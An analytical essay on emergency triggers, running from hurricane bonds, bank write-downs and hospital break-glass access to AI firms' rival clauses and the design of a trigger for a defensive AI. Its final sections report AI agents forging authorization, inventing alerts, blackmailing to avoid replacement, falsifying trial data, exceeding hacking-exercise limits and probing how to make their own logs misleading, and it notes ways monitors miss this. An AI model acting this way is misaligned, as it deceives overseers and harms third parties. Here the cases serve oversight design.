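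Jamaica's payment depends on the hurricane's air pressure, which the government cannot lower, and not on the damage. The government therefore cannot raise the payment by padding a claim, as the Quebec drivers with large deductibles seem to have done. It also still gains from building stronger roofs. With ordinary insurance, a roof that survives the storm reduces the claim, but here the government receives the same money and has one fewer roof to replace.

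The drawback is *basis risk*, the chance that a trigger fails to fire when harm occurs, or fires when it doesn't. In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica as a Category 4 storm, tearing off roofs, ruining crops and cutting power. Its central pressure stayed above the threshold in every box it crossed, so the bond paid nothing. In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa struck the island as a Category 5 storm with a central pressure below 900 millibars, and the bond paid the full $150 million.

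The lack of a payout after Beryl does not prove that the bond's threshold was wrong, although critics called the bond a failure. Investors charge more for a bond that pays out more often, and Jamaica had bought this one for the worst storms. Jamaica's other insurance, through a regional pool, did pay after Beryl. Even a trigger that works can leave most of a loss uncovered. The bond covered less than 2% of Melissa's physical damage, which the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank put at about $8.8 billion.

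Pressure is also an imperfect guide to harm. A weaker storm that stalls over a city may flood more homes than a stronger one that quickly crosses empty hills. Suppose ten hurricanes in a century do serious damage, and the bond pays out for seven of them and for two others that do little. The government gets no payment for three of the ten serious disasters, and two of its nine payments are for storms that did little damage. Adding rainfall and wind speed to the formula might reduce both errors, but it would make the bond harder to price.

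### Bank bonds that disappear in a crisis

Banks sell bonds that convert into shares, or lose all their value, when the bank gets into trouble. These bonds make investors bear losses that might otherwise lead to a government rescue. The usual measured trigger is the ratio of the bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets. Banks calculate this ratio from their own accounts, which can look healthy until very late.

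Share prices respond much faster, so some economists have proposed using them as the trigger. But a share price, unlike a storm's pressure, depends on what investors think the bond will do, a difficulty that Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang explained in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015).

Suppose a bank has 10 shares and, after its ordinary debts, assets worth 22. It also owes 10 on a bond that converts into 30 new shares if the share price falls to 1.00. If investors expect no conversion, each share is worth

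$$\frac{22 - 10}{10} = 1.20,$$

and the bond does not convert. If they expect conversion, there will be 40 shares, each worth

$$\frac{22}{40} = 0.55,$$

and the bond does convert. Either belief makes itself true, although the bank's business is the same in both cases.

This instability gives bondholders a reason to manipulate the market. Their bond was worth 10, but after conversion their 30 shares are worth 16.5. They would gain 6.5 by frightening other investors, for example by selling borrowed shares in large numbers.

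A bond that the trigger wipes out has the opposite problem, because no share price is consistent with the rule. Suppose the bank has only 15 left after its ordinary debts. With the bond still in place, each share is worth 0.50, so the trigger should fire. But wiping out the bond would raise the share price to 1.50, and at that price the trigger should not fire.

Sundaresan and Wang showed that the price settles at a single value only if investors expect conversion to transfer no wealth between shareholders and bondholders. In the first example, the bond would have to convert into 10 shares at 1.00 each. Shareholders would then lose nothing from conversion, so the bond would no longer discourage the bank from taking risks.

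Credit Suisse's bonds had one trigger based on capital and another that depended on officials. In March 2023 customers were withdrawing their money rapidly, and the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to take over Credit Suisse. The capital trigger was far from being met, since Credit Suisse had reported a capital ratio of about 14% at the end of 2022 and the bonds' thresholds were 7% or lower.

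On March 19 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered the bank to write off about 16.5 billion francs of these bonds. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but here the shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs. FINMA said that emergency government support for the bank counted as a "viability event", which allowed a write-off under the contracts. It also relied on an emergency ordinance that the government had amended that day to give FINMA the power to order the write-off.

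In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off was unlawful. It found that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the government's support had supplied cash, not capital. It also held that the ordinance was not a valid legal basis for taking the bondholders' property. The court left for later whether to restore the bonds, and both FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

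FINMA's officials did not stand to make money from the write-off, but they badly needed a deal before markets opened on Monday. The write-off spared UBS the debt. The bondholders, who had the most to lose, had no say in whether the trigger had been met.

### A number, a committee or an official

The table compares the three ways of firing a trigger.

| What fires the trigger | Ease of manipulation | Speed | Likely errors |
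|---|---|---|---|
| A measured quantity | Very hard for a storm's pressure, easier for a share price, and easy for a payment that the company controls | Immediate for a price, days or weeks for a storm | Misses harm that the number does not capture, or fires without harm |
| A committee | Requires misleading or influencing several members, who may have their own money at stake | Days to months | Decides slowly, or favors its members' interests |
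| An official | Depends on one authority's independence and on who can lobby it | Hours or a weekend | Acts out of fear, or exceeds its legal powers |

A measured quantity is the best trigger when nobody with a stake in the payout can change it and it closely tracks the harm. Few emergencies have such a measure. Air pressure works for hurricanes partly because forecasters measure it anyway and have no stake in the bond. A bank's capital ratio is a weaker trigger because the bank calculates it, and at Credit Suisse it did not indicate that a run was coming.

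A committee can recognize a trick that the contract's drafters did not foresee, if its rules allow it to look for one. Committees are slow, but delay matters less for swaps than for a flood or a bank run, because a payment that arrives two months late is still worth almost as much as one made on time. Appointing outsiders who hold no positions would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though someone would still have to choose and pay them.

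Only an official can act within hours on an emergency that no one described in advance. But the Swiss case suggests that correcting a mistake can take years, since the first court ruling came two and a half years after the write-off. A court can order money returned, but it would have no comparable remedy if the trigger had unlocked something that could not be given back.

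## Emergency exceptions in hospital records and AI company rules

Hospitals and some AI companies have emergency exceptions to their rules, and in both cases whoever benefits from the exception also decides when it applies. Hospital staff can open locked patient records by declaring an emergency themselves, because a patient may die while a doctor waits for permission. Hospitals allow this even though a privacy breach cannot be undone. Some AI companies' safety rules let them weaken their own safeguards if a rival builds a dangerous system without proper ones.

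### Breaking the glass

Hospital computer systems normally show staff only the records their jobs require. But staff may need other records when a patient collapses in the wrong department or a nurse covers a colleague's shift on another ward. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis the information matters more than privacy. An unconscious patient can't give consent or tell staff about a penicillin allergy.

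Hospitals therefore allow *break-glass* access, named after the pane people smash to reach a fire alarm. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later. The article also proposes a card for patients to carry, with a "Break Glass" option that appears when a clinician scans it.

In terms of the earlier formula, the hospital lets the trigger fire every time ($q = 1$) and relies on the chance $p$ of catching misuse afterwards. The conditions for relying on later detection look unusually good, because the log survives the emergency, the person who broke the glass cannot avoid appearing in it, and the hospital can discipline or dismiss its own employees.

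The weak point of emergency exceptions is how often staff use them. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined one hospital's access logs and found the uses "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and about 45% of users had done this.

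Most staff who used the override were probably neither handling an emergency nor snooping. Access rules are hard to keep up to date when people's shifts and tasks change, so staff use the override for routine work. A nurse who claims an urgent need to see her patient's record is exaggerating the urgency, but she does need the record.

Routine use makes misuse hard to find. Suppose staff break the glass 50,000 times a month, 50 of them to read about a neighbor or a former spouse. If a reviewer needs five minutes per entry, checking the whole log takes about 4,200 hours, or the full-time work of 26 people. A hospital that checks a random 2% will find one of those 50 cases on average. With $p$ at 0.02, the penalty has to be 50 times the gain to deter anyone. If better access rules cut the total to 500 a month, including the same 50 cases, one reviewer could read every entry in about a week.

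The reviewer also has to be able to recognize misuse. A stated reason such as "patient care" fits honest and dishonest entries equally well. But requiring a doctor to write a long explanation in the middle of a resuscitation defeats the purpose of the exception.

Software can help by flagging unusual entries. Methods in the review include comparing a person's behavior with that of similar colleagues or with past records, much as the Sicilian fire service compared one squad's call-outs with another's. According to the review, detection works less well when the baseline is inaccurate. In a hospital where nearly half the users break the glass, someone who opens ten strangers' records may look normal.

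Punishing every needless override would make staff hesitate in a real emergency. A hospital would do better to use the log to correct its ordinary access rules. If the nurses on one ward use the emergency override every day for patients from the same clinic, they should probably have normal access to those patients' records. A nurse with normal access can snoop without giving a reason, but the emergency log will have fewer entries, so reviewers can look at each one properly.

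### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

An AI company's *safety framework* sets out how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and which safeguards it will then require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, so each company wrote its own restrictions and any exceptions to them.

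OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Models with "High" capability in any of these areas need safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of threat, also need them during development.

Under a section called "Marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its safeguards in an area if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

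- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

When OpenAI announced the clause, it mentioned only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. This makes the clause easier to use. It also makes it harder to check, because outsiders can test a model only after its release.

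OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI does not need an outsider to agree that a rival has been careless.

When OpenAI's advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless release could therefore also lower the standard less visibly, in an ordinary decision to which the three conditions do not apply. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

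Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI had begun revising the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for hacking. She put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%, a rough indication of how much computing a developer could save by dropping a single safeguard. In *Path to Astra* on September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model and linked to the April 2025 framework as the one it was applying.

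OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act. According to the document, the company will keep using its own framework alongside this one, partly for practices that go beyond the law. The rival clause can loosen only those extra practices, since a company can't excuse itself from a legal duty.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

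Anthropic used to make a stricter promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

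A February 2026 rewrite removed the unconditional promise. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic's rules can now become stricter depending on what its competitors do. The company promises to delay development if necessary in two situations, both involving models that could, for example, replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong case that its own is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must match or exceed their precautions.

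The two companies' rules differ most when evidence about rivals is poor. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it is unsure about a rival, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply in that case, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to be sure. Anthropic also makes a much weaker promise to strongly consider pausing in other situations.

Anthropic can still use a rival's carelessness as a reason to go ahead with a risky model. It calls this a *marginal risk analysis*, an argument that its own systems add relatively little to a danger that others already create. More people have to approve such a decision than OpenAI's clause requires.

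| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role |
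| What it must disclose | The change itself, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger | How it compares with competitors, how this affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to encourage regulation |
| Remaining limits | No meaningful increase in overall risk, and stronger safeguards than the rival's | The company's own baseline plans, with no rule that it must stay safer than a careless rival |

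Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its public mission. The Trust's approval is a real check, but the policy does not specify who decides whether an argument about rivals played a "major role".

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind (2025) argued that it was vital for all leading developers to strengthen their security together. Its framework then added that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This was looser than OpenAI's clause because it named no event that would release the company and set no minimum level of protection. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged it an improvement overall but found that it still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

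Meta's 2025 framework built a comparison with rivals into its danger threshold by reserving the highest level of risk for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that wording, a model that was only as dangerous as a rival's might never reach the threshold, so Meta would not need to declare an exception.

OpenAI and Anthropic partly avoid this problem by measuring some dangers against a baseline from a fixed year. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A careless release in 2026 cannot change either baseline, although it can still affect what the company does once a model has crossed the threshold.

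### When a second dangerous model adds to the risk

Anthropic justifies its change by arguing that one company's restraint may achieve little. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. OpenAI similarly points out that its own safeguards would do less to reduce the danger if a rival released a system carelessly.

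This argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If anyone can download a rival's unguarded model that helps design a biological weapon, a terrorist doesn't need OpenAI's, so OpenAI's refusals would prevent few attacks while still frustrating honest biologists. But the argument only holds if the rival's model is about as capable as OpenAI's and as easy to get.

The argument is much weaker for models that might escape their developers' control, because each badly controlled model is a separate source of danger. Suppose a careless company's system has a 4% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careful company's system has a 1% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 5%. If the careful company relaxes until its risk is 3.9%, it is still safer than its rival, but the combined chance rises to 7.7%.

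Staying ahead of the worst developer is therefore a weak limit. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out this example, but the company itself assesses that risk and decides what counts as "meaningfully" increasing it. Ten companies could each add half a percentage point of risk, each consider it too small to matter, and together add almost five points.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared, quoting Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks. Others objected to the whole framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* complained that OpenAI now planned to deal with unforeseen dangers by revising the framework once it knew about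 them. OpenAI had thus described in advance one situation in which it might loosen its safeguards, but had put off deciding how to handle unforeseen dangers.

### How a company could help to meet the condition

The easiest route would be to exaggerate a rival's danger. A company can test a rival's released model and publish the worst answers it gets, but it usually can't see the monitoring that would catch a dangerous user afterwards. It might treat the rival's unpublished safeguards as nonexistent. Its researchers could sincerely overestimate the danger, as many Air Force officers did with Soviet missiles. Security vendors are similarly tempted to exaggerate the threats they describe. It would be better for an outside body to test both companies' models in the same way, with access to safeguards that neither wants to publish.

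A company that releases a stronger model can also speed up the race, because competitors may respond by releasing theirs sooner and testing them less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers and so push other companies to copy them. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The Future of Life Institute has been harsher, criticizing Anthropic in November 2026 for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

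Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's procedure includes a causation test, and one would be hard to apply. The rival decides for itself to cut corners, perhaps under pressure from several competitors at once. Each competitor could argue, like a bank that made the same loans as fifty others, that the outcome would have been the same without it.

A company could also simply allow the condition for an exception to arise, which takes even less effort. It might find a serious weakness in a rival's safeguards and say nothing, or oppose a law that would have required both companies to keep their safeguards. Anthropic's duty to describe its efforts to encourage regulation helps because outsiders can compare the description with the company's lobbying.

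OpenAI's clause has no expiry date and does not require the company to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so it would have to defend the argument again in each one. Repeated approval can become routine, as the hospital override did, but it gives the board and the Trust regular chances to refuse.

### No known use, but one rewritten promise

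As of early December 2026, no company was publicly known to have invoked an exception of this kind. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the core argument on misaligned models consists of eight claims about matters such as the abilities of Anthropic's models and the company's monitoring, and none is a comparison with a rival.

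Recent decisions have mostly tightened the rules instead. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra. In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let its safety measures catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These decisions show that a company can tighten its rules under competitive pressure, but they came during intense public attention to AI safety, which may not last.

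A company that wants looser rules can also rewrite its framework, which is simpler than declaring an exception. Anthropic did this in February 2026, citing a danger that had not yet occurred. This reason is hard to test because nobody can inspect a future rival's safeguards. Still, there is a respectable argument for acting early, since a company that waits until it is losing a race will probably write worse rules. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the thinking behind the change, predicts that some people will be upset by the move away from hard commitments. It also notes that earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

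Under Anthropic's present policy, changing the policy is in one respect easier than using the exception. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, but the board only has to consult the Trust to change the policy, including that requirement. Requiring the Trust's approval for any change that weakens a safeguard would close this gap.

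## Designing an emergency trigger for a defensive AI

The emergency exceptions in hospitals and AI companies loosen rules for people. The risk of giving a defensive AI system a similar exception depends partly on what AI systems do when a rule gets in the way of their task.

### What AI agents have done so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a real case of an AI system causing, inventing or exaggerating an emergency to gain authority. This is only mildly reassuring, because few AI systems have had a mandate that an emergency would widen. The closest real cases involve agents that broke other rules.

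*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 apparent incidents of AI scheming, collected from posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. In one, Claude wrote a message authorizing itself to publish a website, then said that the user had sent it. Another agent invented alerts about popular posts, with view counts, and continued after promising to stop. A third recommended a design that kept it in charge of a larger system, and admitted to a "control bias" when its user objected. Under an emergency trigger, an AI that behaved similarly could forge a declaration of emergency, raise a false alarm or give advice that prolongs the emergency. But a language model picked the 698 incidents out of millions of posts, and the researchers looked into the background of only some of the incidents.

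METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, keeps a smaller list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It scores 44 cases for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the list relies mostly on what companies chose to publish, so worse cases may be missing.

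Staged tests come closer to a false emergency. In 2025 Anthropic gave a Claude model control of the email at a fictional company that was about to replace it. The model sent an executive a veiled blackmail threat under the heading "Urgent: Critical National Security Implications of 5pm Transition". *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model used an outage as a pretext to get another agent's access. Neither test shows how often models would do this in ordinary work, because Anthropic had closed off the harmless options and Huang and colleagues had written the outage into the scenario.

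### How agents misread evidence

There is better evidence that agents distort facts to finish a task. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated jobs in which a performance target conflicted with a legal, ethical or safety rule. Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in none of its 80 runs, and Grok-4.20 broke them in 62.8% of its runs. Most of the models broke them in at least a quarter of their runs.

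An emergency trigger based on a measurement offers little protection if the AI can edit that measurement. In one task, an AI had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified, because the other 25 had a test result of 10.5 and the limit was 10.0. A model called MiniMax-M2.7 treated the 25 results as probable data-entry errors and replaced them with lower ones.

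In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems, apparently all belonging to security firms that check new packages, installed it. Throughout, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated.

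Anthropic's researchers later showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote about that possibility more often but behaved much the same. It abandoned its plan only when a message stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet.

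In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a conflicting network address. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and the model eventually broke into another organization's systems. Nothing suggests that it cut off the target to gain more freedom, but this is still a real example of an agent creating the conditions in which it went beyond its limits.

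*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn from reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores their work. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

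All of this behavior was observed in tests or exercises, none of which involved an emergency trigger. We can reasonably infer that exaggeration is the most likely of the four routes, and that it requires no plan to gain power. An AI rewarded in training for repelling attacks might read ambiguous signs as the emergency that would let it complete its task. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

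### A trigger for one network

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI to defend its computer network. The AI may always block traffic, disconnect machines and restore backups inside that network. It may act outside the network only after someone declares an attack by an unrestricted AI. It may then tell hosting firms, which rent out internet servers, to suspend the servers the attack is coming from. The hosting firms have agreed to this by contract. Without their consent, the AI would have to break into other people's computers, which is normally a crime whatever the reason.

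| Part of the trigger | Rule | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Two or more substations have lost their control systems, defenses inside the network have failed, and the intruder keeps changing its method within seconds of each block | The air-pressure thresholds in Jamaica's hurricane bond |
| Evidence | Electricity meters and telecom records that neither the AI nor its operators can alter | The phone logs and GPS trackers that exposed the Sicilian firefighters |
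| Who declares | Two people on duty at an outside desk that serves many companies and pays fixed salaries | The outside experts who rule on disputed default swaps |
| What it unlocks | A one-hour suspension of named servers, for which the electricity company pays the hosting firms somewhat more than their losses | Bagehot's high interest rate for emergency loans |
| When it lapses | After one hour, unless two different people see new evidence and renew it | Anthropic's risk reports, which reopen any argument about rivals every few months |
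| Review | Outside investigators examine every use within a week, including whether the AI or the company caused or allowed the attack | State investigators in firefighter arson cases |

Nobody can read an attacker's instructions during an attack, so the condition treats speed as a sign that an AI is acting without human approval. This creates basis risk, since an AI that waited an hour between attempts would not meet the condition, while a human gang with good software might. Responding to the gang would do little harm, because a gang that has disabled two substations is also an emergency. Missing the slow AI is more serious, as the company would get no outside help against a more careful attacker.

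The AI may send the desk its own assessment, but the desk should record it only as a claim. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest treating training data the same way, so that a company's claim that its product is safe counts only as evidence that the company made the claim. They also recommend using a separate AI predictor to check proposed actions, one whose training does not reward it for the effects of its forecasts. The desk could use such a predictor to estimate whether suspending a server would stop the attack and whether it would cut off a hospital that shares the machine.

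Fixed salaries would remove the desk's financial interest in declaring emergencies. But its staff might still expect more blame for a missed attack than for a false alarm, as the officials who dealt with Silicon Valley Bank probably did. Publishing both kinds of error would help a little.

The desk would also have to withstand pressure from the AI. Agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a UK AISI hacking exercise. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. One refusal is weak evidence, but it supports leaving the decision to people who can check a request and turn it down.

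The AI's own instructions should state the ban on outside action plainly. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent at a university lab that exceeded its authority. Its instructions were to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". Clear prohibitions worked better in Anthropic's replays of an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In replays from about the point of the attack, the model continued to access the company's systems 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the system forbade access, and to zero when the operator forbade it.

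### Testing the design against the four routes

The AI or someone at the electricity company could cause an attack, as Vikas Singla did when he attacked a hospital to frighten potential customers. They would gain little, because declaring an emergency unlocks only short suspensions that cost the company money. The review also examines what the AI did before the attack, following the rule that courts must now consider how a police officer came to be in danger. Investigators would therefore notice if the AI had used bait to draw an attacker in, even though such bait might be lawful and would have passed the Supreme Court's test for police who knock on doors.

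If the desk suspects the AI during an attack, the desk can order the suspensions itself. Unlike the town in Robinson's example, which must rely on the arsonist, the company does not need to rely on the AI.

Permitting an attack is harder to detect, because an AI that does not respond to early signs may have missed them. The company could plant harmless intrusions and see whether the AI reports them, much as FBI agents posed as both sides of a ransomware case. It could also compare the AI with systems that defend similar networks, as the Sicilian fire service compared squads. But Højmark and colleagues found examples of models recognizing a test and choosing the answer they thought the graders wanted, so a good score on planted intrusions is weak evidence that the AI would report real ones.

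The company could check whether the AI exaggerates by running it on a copy of the network where nothing is wrong, just as the Seattle television station tested Office Depot with new computers. The desk should also keep a record of the AI's requests and how they turned out, so that it can check them as Eisenhower checked the earlier bomber forecasts.

During an attack, the desk should check the outside measurements before reading the AI's explanation. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

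The one-hour limit is the main protection against prolonging, but the AI should not be responsible for enforcing it. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic's researchers reminded it of the exercise's limits immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The hosting firms should therefore restore the servers after an hour unless the desk tells them otherwise.

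The AI also needs an easy way to hand the problem to people. In one of the incidents, an unreleased research model's target shut down partway through the exercise. In replays, Anthropic offered the model a way to abandon the task without penalty. The model accepted every time if it had just lost its target, but only 40% of the time once it had started debating whether the internet was real. The offer should be in the AI's instructions from the start.

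If the company uses the trigger every week, it should correct the AI's ordinary permissions, just as a hospital should correct its access rules when staff routinely override them.

### Where an AI differs from a human agent

For people, fines and prison make up much of the penalty $F$ in the earlier formula, but an AI has no money to lose and cannot go to prison. Its developer can retrain or replace it, but nobody knows whether that prospect would deter it. The prospect might even do harm, since in Anthropic's 2025 simulations the threat of replacement alone sometimes led models to attempt blackmail. The penalty should therefore fall on the electricity company and the developer, who can pay it and can change the system.

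The cost $c$ is also close to zero for an AI, which can keep trying without getting tired. Suppose a false request has a one-in-1,000 chance of fooling the desk. If the AI makes 2,000 such requests and each chance is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. Limiting the AI to one request a week cuts the chance to 5% over a year. The desk would then need the power to declare an emergency without a request, in case a real attack came after the AI had used that week's request on a false alarm.

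A second opinion is less useful when it comes from a copy of the same model. Two independent dentists will rarely both recommend filling a healthy tooth, but two copies of a model that share a flaw may make the same mistake every time.

Copies can also encourage one another. Lu and Bengio describe later findings about the OpenAI agents, about 700 in all, that took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found a shortcut to their test's answers and attacked the company mainly to learn how to make those answers look legitimate. One agent noted that such an attack was outside its scope, then wrote, "Peers doing it. We should continue."

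A fresh copy can still catch a mistake caused by the situation the original copy was in. The copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence out of context judged it far better than the one working on the task. The desk could reasonably show the raw measurements to a fresh copy, but it shouldn't count that copy's answer as independent.

People also cannot review every action of a large group of agents as fast as the agents act. In the OpenAI incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Staff noticed some unauthorized communication in May but did not recognize the wider risk until July. The desk therefore decides only whether the emergency exists and which servers to suspend.

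An AI is in some ways easier to investigate than an arsonist, because a log can record everything the AI does, whereas a fire may destroy the evidence of who started it. But the AI must not be able to tamper with the log. In the OpenAI incident, about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had run small tests of ways to make their activity records misleading. Lu and Bengio recommend sending a record of each agent's actions through a one-way channel to a separate monitor.

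Someone also has to search the whole log. Anthropic found three of its incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed the fourth because the scan had overlooked the transcripts containing that incident.

Investigators can also replay an AI's decisions, which no court can do with a defendant's. Anthropic's research model eventually recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was less reassuring than it had seemed.

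Replays could help show what the agent would have done in other circumstances, a question juries in entrapment cases cannot answer. Suppose the defensive AI asks for a declaration in 60% of replays when this would widen its powers, but in 20% when it would only alert the desk. If nothing else differs between the replays, the prospect of wider powers must be affecting its judgment.

Replays are not exact. Anthropic used another model to imitate the systems Claude had dealt with, and an imitation may behave differently from a real network. Questioning the AI is also imperfect, because its answers can depend on who it expects to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers told it that its operators would not read the reply.

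### If the trigger fires too late

A trigger with this many checks may fire only after the damage is done. Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, predicts in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* that attackers will soon deploy groups of cooperating agents on purpose. If those agents can do their damage in seconds, a desk that takes 15 minutes to answer would be too slow to stop them.

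There is little public evidence about how fast such attacks would be, but Anthropic's incidents give a rough idea. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. In one run of about 2,070 actions, Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 45 actions to get from finding the real company to downloading all its users' email addresses, or between 13 and 44 minutes if the actions were evenly spaced. A desk that answered in 15 minutes might have been just in time. But the model was solving an exercise and spent most of the run on another target, so an attacker built for speed could be much faster.

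The delay applies only to action outside the network. The AI can disconnect the substations' computers as soon as it detects an intruder, without asking anyone, and this may prevent much of the damage.

The company could also make the mildest outside power automatic, and the AI would have no part in declaring the emergency. When the meters and telecom records met the condition, the hosting firms would suspend the servers for ten minutes while the desk decided whether to extend the suspension.

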